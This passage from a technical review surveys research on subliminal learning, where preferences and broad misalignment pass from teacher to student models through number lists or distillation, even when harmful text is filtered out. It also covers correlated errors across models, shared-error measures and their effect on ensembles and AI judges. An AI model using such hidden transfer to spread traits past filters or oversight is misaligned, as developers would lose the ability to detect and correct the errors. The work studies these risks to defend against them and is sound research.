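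and a square can't be negative. Suppose c = −2 and both α and ε are 0.1. Learning the wrong year lowers the teacher's score for 87 by 0.2. The student then lowers its own score for 87, and its score for 1931 rises by 0.04, although it has seen only numbers.

A student that starts from different weights has its own coupling, so c² becomes c(teacher) · c(student). If these are −2 and 1, copying the teacher's change in *n* lowers the student's score for 1931 by 0.02. Over many outputs, the squares add up, but the products have mixed signs and largely cancel. They cancel less if both models have learned similar associations. Hadley and Gultepe suggest, for example, that a model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Any model trained on enough English might have that coupling.

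The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, which is zero if the two scores are unrelated. It also covers only one step, because after that the student's weights are no longer the ones for which the couplings were equal.

Kitkana and Arora tested the effect of many training steps on a small network for handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using a loss that covered only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained on images of random noise to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

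On average, each training step pushed the student only slightly toward recognising digits. The gradient that matched the meaningless outputs and the one that improved digit recognition were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this common part from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, and the student still matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. They needed the correct digits to compute what to remove, so a developer who doesn't know which error a teacher has can't do the equivalent. A penalty that kept the student close to its starting behaviour, strongest early in training, only reduced the final accuracy to 49%.

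### Models that share less than their weights

The theorem shows that a shared start is sufficient for a small push towards the teacher, but not that it is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether it is necessary in practice. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models in which they could vary the random initial weights, the pretraining text and its order separately.

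Each teacher was trained to prefer an animal and then wrote lists of numbers, which were used to train a student. Control students were trained on lists written by the same base model without the preference. Tang and colleagues repeated this with many training settings and counted the successful runs, in which the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. The last column of the table gives the median rise in that probability over the matched control, in percentage points, for the successful runs only.

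| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
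| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row. Based on the observed counts, chance would seldom have produced successes in more than about 2% to 6% of runs, so even a 14% success rate is clearly above noise. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but in Pythia a shared start helps a great deal, and a fully shared model helps far more. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, four in five runs failed to beat the controls, and half of the successful runs rose by less than a point, though one rose by 61 points.

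Only the "same model" rows describe forks. Models in the second row began pretraining with the same random weights but learned everything separately, so they are much less closely related than two forks of a finished model.

Using the same model gives a smaller advantage in OLMo. Sharing the training text helps slightly, but sharing only the initial weights doesn't help at all. This would make sense if OLMo's couplings came mostly from its training text and Pythia's came partly from its random initial weights, but the experiment doesn't test that. The result means that models from different developers aren't necessarily safe from each other's errors if they trained on the same web pages.

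Transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after they had trained long enough to damage their general language ability, and a developer would probably have stopped earlier. The OLMo models showed almost no such damage. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than lists of numbers.

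Tang and colleagues had some trouble establishing which models were related. One set of Pythia variants was released as models with different initial weights, but their initial weights were the same, so the team had to train two new models for the comparison. Anyone who relies on a lineage record might want to check it against the models' weights.

### Good teachers and receptive students

Two related models don't necessarily affect each other equally. Tang and colleagues took thirteen checkpoints from Pythia-160M's pretraining and used each as a teacher and as a student for all the others. They predicted the strength of transfer by multiplying one number for the teacher by one for the student, with a correction for how close together the two checkpoints were in pretraining. In this and similar grids of teacher-student pairs, the formula explained 90% to 97% of the variation in held-out pairs.

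How much a model learns from teachers can differ considerably from how much it affects the models it teaches. The checkpoint from step 85,000 learned little from any teacher, but the numbers it wrote had a larger effect on later checkpoints than on itself. If a developer tested this checkpoint by having it teach its own copy, the weak result would make it look harmless.

In mutual distillation, this could make one fork act like the hub in the linear model, even though the exchange looks equal because each fork receives the other's outputs. The stronger sender would change its peer a lot while changing little itself. Tang and colleagues kept every teacher fixed, so they didn't observe such an exchange directly.

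A teacher that shows a trait more strongly doesn't always pass it on more strongly. In experiments where teachers learned a preference from synthetic documents, writing those documents in the first person strengthened the teachers' preference but weakened its transfer to students. Placing the preference at the start of a document instead of the end hardly changed the teachers but greatly reduced what the students picked up. Two forks that make an error equally often might therefore differ in how readily they pass it on.

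### What carries the trait

Researchers disagree about what in the teacher's text carries the trait, and their explanations imply different things about which models are at risk.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to a steering vector, a fixed direction that can be added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour towards a trait. The teacher's vector was its average activations under the instruction to love an animal minus those under a neutral instruction. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding it to a model without the instruction made that model's numbers transfer the preference. During training, the student developed a similar vector, and undoing this change removed more than half of the student's new preference.

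If this explanation is right, transfer between unrelated models should fail, since each model represents "cat" by a different direction. Blank and colleagues checked this with Qwen and OLMo models. A model's own vector for a trait usually made it better at predicting numbers it had written with that trait. But OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

Hadley and Gultepe found the vector in only some students. They gave teachers a preference for an animal either by instruction or by adding a vector directly. Students of the teachers with an added vector developed a matching one. Students of the instructed teachers showed no such vector, even though they acquired the preference at least as strongly. The conflict with Blank and colleagues' result may come partly from the measurements. Hadley and Gultepe compared their students with a vector for the animal itself, from prompts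 such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues used the vector of the instruction. This difference doesn't explain everything, because Hadley and Gultepe also tried to learn a steering vector from the instructed teacher's numbers and failed.

They think that accidental connections in the weights carry the trait. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise increased the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model, whereas it should have weakened the transfer if meaningful connections carried the trait. This agrees with the simplified version of the theorem, in which added random couplings increase the average of c² but don't change the average of c(teacher) · c(student) if the two models have separate noise.

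Accidental connections can't easily explain the transfer that Tang and colleagues found between models with nothing in common. Their tests suggest that the explanation varies by model. They counted how often a teacher with a preference began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, so the frequencies alone carried much of the trait. In OLMo, they preserved only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies shuffled the numbers across a teacher's lists, which preserves the frequencies but destroys the order, and found that this removed most of the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma.

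Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on the training method. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning only with LoRA, and only with optimizers such as Adam that adjust the step size for each weight. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights, and with plain gradient descent, provided the learning rate was high enough. So neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary, although they may make the effect much more common.

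The most reliable early results don't help decide this, because they came from OpenAI models that researchers fine-tuned through the company's interface. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that fine-tuning works.

Current evidence doesn't justify treating any of these explanations as a safety rule. For example, the claim that only LoRA passes traits on already has a counterexample, so a developer can't rely on training all the weights of every fork to prevent traits from spreading.

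### When the student writes the text

In all the experiments with numbers, the teacher wrote the training data. On-policy distillation doesn't use teacher-written data, but Askin and colleagues found that misalignment still passes to the student. They made a teacher give harmful answers in one field, which also made it give harmful answers in others. The student started from the same original model and trained on harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of the Llama-3.1-8B student's answers that were coherent but harmful, averaged over four teachers.

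| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Teacher's text and full probabilities, forward KL | 71.5 | 31.8 |

The original model's misalignment rate was 6.7%, and the teachers' average was 83.3%. On general prompts, a student that wrote its own text became almost as misaligned as one that copied the teacher's full probabilities. Training on mathematics had much less effect, even with about six times as many examples, though it still roughly quadrupled the original rate.

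Askin and colleagues removed all harmful text before each update to test whether the student became misaligned because the teacher reinforced harmful text the student occasionally wrote. The filter left 80% to 85% of the samples, and after three passes the student was as misaligned as it was without filtering.

The teacher's scores mattered more than the text it scored. In a test with another model, Qwen3-14B, one teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring and another on sports summaries. When the medical teacher did the scoring, the student's harmful rate was 52.8% with that teacher's own answers and 51.7% with the sports teacher's. When the sports teacher did the scoring, the rate was 16.4% with its own answers and 12.8% with the medical teacher's. The Llama student's harmful rate also rose, to 21.8%, when a misaligned teacher supplied probabilities for correct worked solutions to mathematics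 problems.

This result probably differs from the previous section's because of how often the student writes the affected tokens. In that section, reverse KL seldom passed on a planted error unless the student already made it occasionally, and those errors depended on one or two tokens that the student almost never wrote. Broad misalignment probably changes the teacher's probabilities slightly for many common words, which the student writes all the time. If so, on-policy distillation between forks would pass on a general tendency, such as guessing confidently, much faster than one wrong date.

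Tang and colleagues tested unrelated teachers, which Askin and colleagues did not. The student models continued the openings of ordinary documents, with all mentions of the target animal removed, while a teacher that preferred the animal scored every possible next token. Every Pythia-160M student showed a stronger preference for the animal than its control, and sharing initial weights or pretraining text with the teacher did not consistently strengthen the effect. Among pairs of models that differed in size or family, the preference transferred in 26 of 30. In 13 of the 30, the outside teacher transferred more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

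Shared starting weights may matter less here because the teacher's probabilities include the animal's name. The word "bear" is the same token for both models, so a student can learn to favour it without sharing the teacher's weights. Tang and colleagues ran a related version that used forward KL and only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. When they excluded 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer within one model fell sharply but didn't vanish, and almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

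The same could happen with a date. A teacher that has learned 1931 may give that year slightly more probability wherever a year could come next, and the student would receive this signal even if 1931 never appeared in its training text. Removing wrong answers from that text therefore wouldn't remove the signal.

Distillation from an aligned teacher can also correct a related model that is misaligned. Askin and colleagues distilled misaligned students from an aligned teacher on general prompts, and with all three training methods the students' rate of misalignment returned almost to the original model's. A misaligned teacher never made an aligned student as misaligned as itself. If two forks teach each other, this difference might favour the good behaviour, although Askin and colleagues think it may depend on the extensive safety training these models had already received. No such training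 would counteract an error in the original model.

### Why developers choose related teachers

Ma and colleagues found that a teacher from outside the family can make training much worse, so outside teachers are not a simple remedy for the errors that relatives share or the traits they may pass on more easily. Their student normally learned mathematics from a specialist that they had made by reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint as the student. In one experiment, they replaced this specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics, and changed nothing else.

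The experiment used two versions of on-policy distillation. One scores only the token the student wrote, and the other uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two years of AIME, an American mathematics contest.

| Mathematics teacher | Tokens scored | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | – | 45.4 | 54.5 |
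| Specialist from the same checkpoint | One | 51.5 | 65.3 |
| Specialist from the same checkpoint | 64 | 51.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | One | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 64 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The student gained nothing from the outside teacher in the first version. In the second, training broke down around step 18 and the student lost nearly all its ability in mathematics. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the student and the outside teacher. Before training, the reverse KL per token was about 0.19 with the outside teacher and 0.04 with the specialist. The outside teacher assigned low probability to much of the student's text, so its scores were more useful for showing the student what to avoid than what to write instead.

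This experiment tested only one outside teacher in one field, and that teacher differed from the specialist in size and training as well as in origin, so the result can't show that ancestry itself was the cause. A closely related teacher can also have trouble with a student's text. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used a student and a larger teacher that were both distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The more of the student's reasoning the teacher had to continue from, the less often it reached the right answer. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation between different model families did transfer a preference, though a preference is far simpler to learn than contest mathematics.

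Still, a developer will choose a teacher that raises the student's scores over one that destroys them. Another round of distillation also helps. Ma and colleagues ran a second round with new specialists for mathematics and instruction following, which raised the result from 0.937 to 0.986 on a scale where 0 is the original student and 1 is the level of the first specialists. Each round adds another generation with the same ancestry.

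The low KL that makes a related model easy to learn from also limits the errors it can correct. If a specialist and its student both inherited a probability of 0.8 for 1931, the student's score for writing 1931 is ln(0.8) − ln(0.8) = 0, so the specialist does not correct the error. An outside teacher that gave 1931 a probability of 0.01 would produce a score of −4.4. This would give the student the correction it needs, but Ma and colleagues think large negative scores on many tokens at once destabilised their training.

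Outside models can still contribute through text, as gpt-oss-120b did for Ma and colleagues' common checkpoint without any such breakdown. At that stage, an outside model can correct an error before the forks inherit it, but every fork also inherits the outside model's own errors.

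## Measuring shared errors and what they cost an ensemble

Related teachers make training easier, but they also leave a group of models with shared errors. Counting these errors requires comparing the models' answers question by question, and the result depends a good deal on the measure.

### Four measures of shared error

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70% of the questions and both are wrong on 10%, including 6% on which they choose the same wrong option. Their raw agreement, the share of questions on which they give the same answer, is therefore 76%. Most of this agreement comes from accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%. At 90% accuracy, independent models would agree on more than 81%. Raw agreement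 therefore rises as models improve, even if the models are independent.

One way to avoid this is to consider only the questions that both models get wrong. In the example, the models give the same answer on 60% of those, compared with 33% if each chose at random among the three wrong options. This measure ignores how often both models are wrong, so a pair that almost never errs on the same question can still score 100%. The 33% chance level also assumes that models choose each wrong option equally often. If one option accounts for 70% of each model's mistakes and the other two for 15% each, independent models will agree on 53.5% of the questions they both get wrong.

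A third measure is the correlation between the models' residuals. A residual is the gap between a model's output and the truth, which for right-or-wrong answers is just 0 or 1. If both models have the error rate e,

error correlation = (share of questions both get wrong − e²) / (e · (1 − e))

Here the error correlation is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.375. It counts two different wrong answers as a shared error. It also misses any error that is the same on every question, because a correlation only measures how residuals vary around their averages. If three forecasters all overstate every probability by 0.1, their error correlation can be zero, but the average of their forecasts is still 0.1 too high.

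Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for accuracy, distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the models' probabilities. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). For questions with K options,

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁ · p₂

expected agreement = q₁ · q₂ + (1 − q₁) · (1 − q₂) / (K − 1)

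CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The sum runs over the options. Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to an option, and q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The table compares the four measures for the example, assuming each model puts all its probability on its chosen answer.

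| Measure | This pair | Independent models of the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 76% | 65% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Error correlation | 0.375 | 0 |
| CAPA | 0.31 | 0 |

CAPA can understate how similar forks are. It measures observed agreement as the chance that one answer sampled from each model will match, so even identical copies score below 1 when they split probability between answers. If two identical copies assign a probability of 0.7 to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question, their observed and expected agreement are both 0.58, so their CAPA is zero.

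### What correlation does to an average and a vote

Error correlation is the measure that determines how much averaging helps. Suppose M models have errors with variance s², and any two of them have the error correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors contains M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by M² gives

variance of the average = s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. The average of independent models would have a variance of s² divided by their number, so the correlated group is worth

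effective number of models = M / (1 + (M − 1) · ρ)

This can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Error correlation ρ | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In the linear model, mutual training gave four models an error correlation of 0.526. By the formula, an ensemble of the four is equivalent to about 1.55 independent models.

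Shared errors weaken a majority vote in a similar way. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 · 0.2² · 0.8 = 9.6% of cases and all three in 0.2³ = 0.8%, so the vote is wrong in 10.4%. Now suppose that in half of all cases a single random draw determines whether all three models are right or wrong, while their errors stay independent in the other half. The vote is then wrong in ½ · 20% + ½ · 10.4% = 15.2% of cases, which halves its advantage over a single model. Unanimous answers become less reliable by a larger factor, as the share of them that are wrong rises from 1.5% to 13.7%.

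More voters would help only in the cases without a shared draw, so the error could never fall below 10%. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that a similar floor exists in a smoother model. There, each model has a hidden score made of a common factor and an individual part, and it errs when the score falls below a threshold. With an unlimited number of models of accuracy α, even the best rule for combining their answers errs with probability

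Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between hidden scores. (This is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.) For α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the floor is 11.7%. The individual parts cancel out in a large enough group, but the vote still fails whenever the common factor is bad enough to make most of the models err. Turkmen and colleagues also show that the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models if errors are independent. With correlated errors, a weaker model from another family can be worth more than a stronger one that repeats the group's mistakes.

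Shared errors also affect models that grade or teach other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. They also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. If this carries over to models that teach each other, mutual distillation gradually removes the differences that made it useful.

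### Shared mistakes on two leaderboards

The largest study of such errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. They also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

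When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choice. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed on wrong answers more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs agreed most on wrong answers. The first row of the table gives the predicted agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. On Hugging Face, the two models also have different architectures and are of average size and generation. The other rows show how much each feature adds to this baseline.

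| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not recorded |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 |
| Share of variation explained | 34% | 61% |

On Hugging Face, a common company and architecture together added almost three times as much to agreement as higher accuracy did. Models of different sizes also agreed less. On HELM, higher accuracy added about six times as much as a common company. For the résumé ratings, the average correlation between residuals was about 0.65. More accurate models again had more strongly correlated errors, but sharing a company made no significant difference. The standard errors of the leaderboard estimates, which are 0.005 or less, probably overstate their precision. The 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face come from only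 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent observations.

On HELM, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. This is easy to explain, because Meta built the first model on a related text-only model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed even more, although they come from different companies. They were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different answers to only about four of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Independent training is a very unlikely explanation for such a close match, but the answers alone can't show whether the two models share weights, whether one taught the other, or whether the leaderboard recorded one model's answers twice.

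Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated ratings would affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole increase. In a related simulation, firms hired the best applicants when they used each AI company's latest model. Those models agreed more than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

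### Vision, forecasting and law

All of the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Studies published in 2026 have found much the same in other fields.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images, drawn from eight families. On 20,001 questions from the VQAv2 benchmark, the average error correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between families. Bugaud summarises all the correlations as an effective dimension of 2.86 and equates this with fewer than three independent voters. This dimension is a participation ratio, the square of the number of models divided by the sum of all squared correlations. It differs from the effective number of models in the averaging formula above because squaring makes moderate correlations count for less. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.55, which gives an effective number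 of about 1.7 in that formula.

Model family accounts for little of that loss. Eight models with a correlation of 0.53, one from each family, would also have an effective number of 1.7. Even an unlimited number of models from different families, with the same correlation, would be equivalent to fewer than two independent models. Choosing models from different families avoids the worst overlap but leaves most of the shared error.

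Voting therefore helped little. On VQAv2, weighting the votes by accuracy gave 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. Choosing the best available answer to every question would have given 95.1%. On GQA, another image benchmark, the weighted vote scored 64.0%, slightly below the best model's 64.3%. A small classifier, trained on questions with known answers to predict which candidate to trust, raised the score to 66.5%. The models' answers evidently contained information that the vote didn't use, but extracting it required training on known answers.

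Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula, three such models are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but excluding the 154 cases where this was most likely changed the mean only to 0.78.

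The effective number is a fair estimate of how little averaging would help here, but the correlation overstates how much the models share mistaken beliefs. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, so the three errors for each question all include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities that vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and half of the events happen. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25/0.26 = 0.96. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research. That comparison is only informative if the human figures come from similarly unpredictable questions and the same calculation.

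All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 0.07 to 0.14 on average. Correlation would not reveal this shared error, and averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 0.11.

Newer models performed no better as a group on Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, and a majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models averaged 75%, so the vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

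Manrique and colleagues also report that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. We can't compare this with the 60% from HELM without knowing what figure random choices would produce. For example, if the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models choosing at random among three wrong options would already average 67%.

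### Why accurate models might share errors

The component-sharing hypothesis holds that models with common components, such as training data or a base model, are more likely to give correlated outputs. Consistent with this hypothesis, Kim and colleagues found that company and architecture predict shared mistakes. They also found that models from different providers share many mistakes, especially if the models are accurate. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern using CAPA. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, so training within one company can't be the only cause of shared mistakes.

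Hard questions could produce such a correlation even if the models had no connection to each other. Suppose that on any given question the models err independently, with a 5% error rate on four fifths of the questions and 80% on the remaining fifth. Each model's overall error rate is 20%, and the error correlation between any two of them is 0.56. A majority vote of three would be wrong 18.5% of the time, barely better than one model. With the shared draw from the earlier example, the same correlation would give 15.8%, so the correlation between pairs doesn't by itself determine a vote's error rate.

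Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the measured correlation difficulty could explain. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both this paper and the study by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty:

probability of a correct response = Φ(a · θ + d)

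Here d is higher for easier items, and a sets how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, which also allows for a wrong option that all models tend to choose. They fitted this formula to data from the same two leaderboards, subtracted its predictions from the actual results and correlated what remained. The correlations were strongly positive when they assumed that all items were equally difficult, but most of the correlation disappeared when difficulty could vary, and some pairs became slightly negatively correlated.

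This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate the difficulty of the questions from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share some training and design, almost no correlation remained, because questions that all of these models got wrong counted as hard. When they added models from other developers that got some of those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. In a similar test, forty classifiers of the same type, random forests trained to predict income, looked independent until Jo and colleagues added other types.

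In the bridge example, if every model in the group gives the wrong year, 1931, the analysis classifies the question as hard and finds no excess agreement, whether the error came from a common web page, ancestor or teacher. Jo and colleagues prove more generally that any pattern of right and wrong answers could have come from independent models, if we assume the questions have enough hidden properties. Someone therefore has to decide in advance, on grounds other than statistics, which kinds of agreement not to count as evidence of dependence.

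The result was somewhat clearer in the Hugging Face data, where the models formed two clusters when Jo and colleagues allowed them two abilities instead of one. The clusters matched the models' origins, such as a common contributor or model family. They didn't correspond to strengths in particular subjects or closely follow overall accuracy. Some of the correlation in these data therefore seems to be related to shared development, though we can't tell from the clusters which part of that development matters.

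Mislabelled questions could explain why accurate models appear to share more errors. Suppose models err independently on four-option questions, choosing evenly among the wrong options, and the answer key is wrong on 4% of questions. Two models with a true error rate of 30% would give the same answer on 41% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models with a true error rate of 5%, the figure would be 90%, because most of their supposed mistakes are correct answers to mislabelled questions. CAPA would be 0.06 for the first pair and 0.41 for the second, even though both pairs err independently.

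Real benchmarks contain such questions. Manrique and colleagues found that one of the hardest questions in the Colombian set had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and that others were ambiguous or depended on a document the models hadn't received. However, all 15 models failed together on only five questions, so these flaws can't explain all of the vote's loss. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty wasn't an important cause of the trend with accuracy. This conflicts less with Jo and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because difficulty could cause much of the overall correlation without making it rise with accuracy. Goel and colleagues' result also doesn't rule out errors in the answer key.

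Shared training data plausibly explains the mistakes that are real. Spiro suggests it as a cause of the forecasting errors, along with similar architectures and similar training on human feedback. As evidence, Spiro compared the models' biases in five subject areas with those of human forecasters on questions from before ChatGPT appeared. The correlation was 0.87, as one would expect if the models had learned their biases from human writing. But five subject areas is a very small sample, and the correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For later questions, the correlation was −0.28.

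Accurate models may also converge because there are a limited number of good ways to solve a problem. Goel and colleagues cite work that found that more capable models have more similar internal representations. Manrique and colleagues favour this kind of explanation because the models in their study clustered by ability rather than provider. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they clustered the models by raw agreement, which accuracy inflates. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had accuracies of 87% and 90.5%, so they must both have been right on at least 77% of the questions. Two strong models would cluster together on this measure even if all their mistakes were different, so the clusters are weak evidence about lineage.

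### Agreement after discussion

Models can also become more alike during a conversation, with no change to their weights. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), groups of language models reviewed code, job applicants and scientific papers over five rounds. After each round, the reviewers saw a summary or the full text of what the others had written. In most settings, the variance of their scores fell by about half or more. Most groups were copies of one model with different instructions, but groups of different models also converged.

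The discussions reduced security flaws in the code by up to 50% overall. But among the programs the reviewers approved, some kinds of flaw became more common from round to round. Several of these, such as unsafe redirection to other web addresses, recurred with different models. In the hiring task, Ganesh and colleagues instructed one reviewer to be biased for two rounds. The other reviewers adopted the bias and kept it after the instruction ended.

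Anyone who measures correlation to learn about training should collect each model's answer before it sees the others'. Answers from the end of a discussion would mix what the models had in common from training with what they had just copied from each other.

### What estimates of distillation can add

Kim and colleagues' regression can separate the effect of a shared company from the effect of accuracy, to the extent that the two vary independently. It can't isolate the effect of distillation, because it has no variable for a model's teachers. Ma and colleagues, for instance, trained their models on answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The regression would count that teacher and one of its students as models from different companies, so any errors that passed between them would raise the agreement between supposedly unrelated models. If many developers used the same teacher, its errors would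 raise the baseline agreement for all pairs and look like a general feature of language models.

The architecture variable has a related problem because it groups forks with pairs of models that may have only their architecture in common. The increase of 0.076 is an average over both kinds of pair, so it probably understates the effect of shared weights.

Estimates of who taught whom could fill part of this gap. Jang and colleagues' method recognised DeepSeek-R1's writing style in two students and twelve of their descendants. This shows that some undocumented teaching can be detected. One could add the method's scores to the regression and test whether models with the same likely teacher share more mistakes than other pairs of equal accuracy. However, the method can only choose among the candidate teachers it is given, and later training can erase the style, so a low score doesn't rule out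 distillation.

Controlled experiments, such as those with codistillation on CIFAR-100, have shown that training on another model's outputs can make shared mistakes more common. Nobody can yet calculate from the leaderboard data how much of the 42% or 60% agreement between released models came from such training. Even the DeepSeek-R1 family wouldn't settle this, because its twelve descendants all started from the weights of the two students. Any mistake they share could have come from the teacher's text or from an older base model.

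## Testing a group of models for a spreading error and containing it

Nobody can tell from released models' answers alone whether a shared mistake came from distillation. But a developer who trains the group can record which model taught which, measure how often each model makes an error before distillation starts, and plant a harmless error in one model to see how far it spreads.

### Recording the lineage, or recovering it

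A lineage record should cover every teacher, including models that only wrote, labelled or filtered training data. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) record lineage as graphs that link models, datasets, benchmarks, websites and commercial interfaces. They assign each link one of 13 types, such as copied weights, distillation or generated training text. They drew these graphs by hand for 15 model families and recorded 2,778 dependencies, reaching up to nine links back from a finished model. In one documented case they found, Anthropic accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on text that Claude 3 had hallucinated, and the new model produced the same hallucinations.

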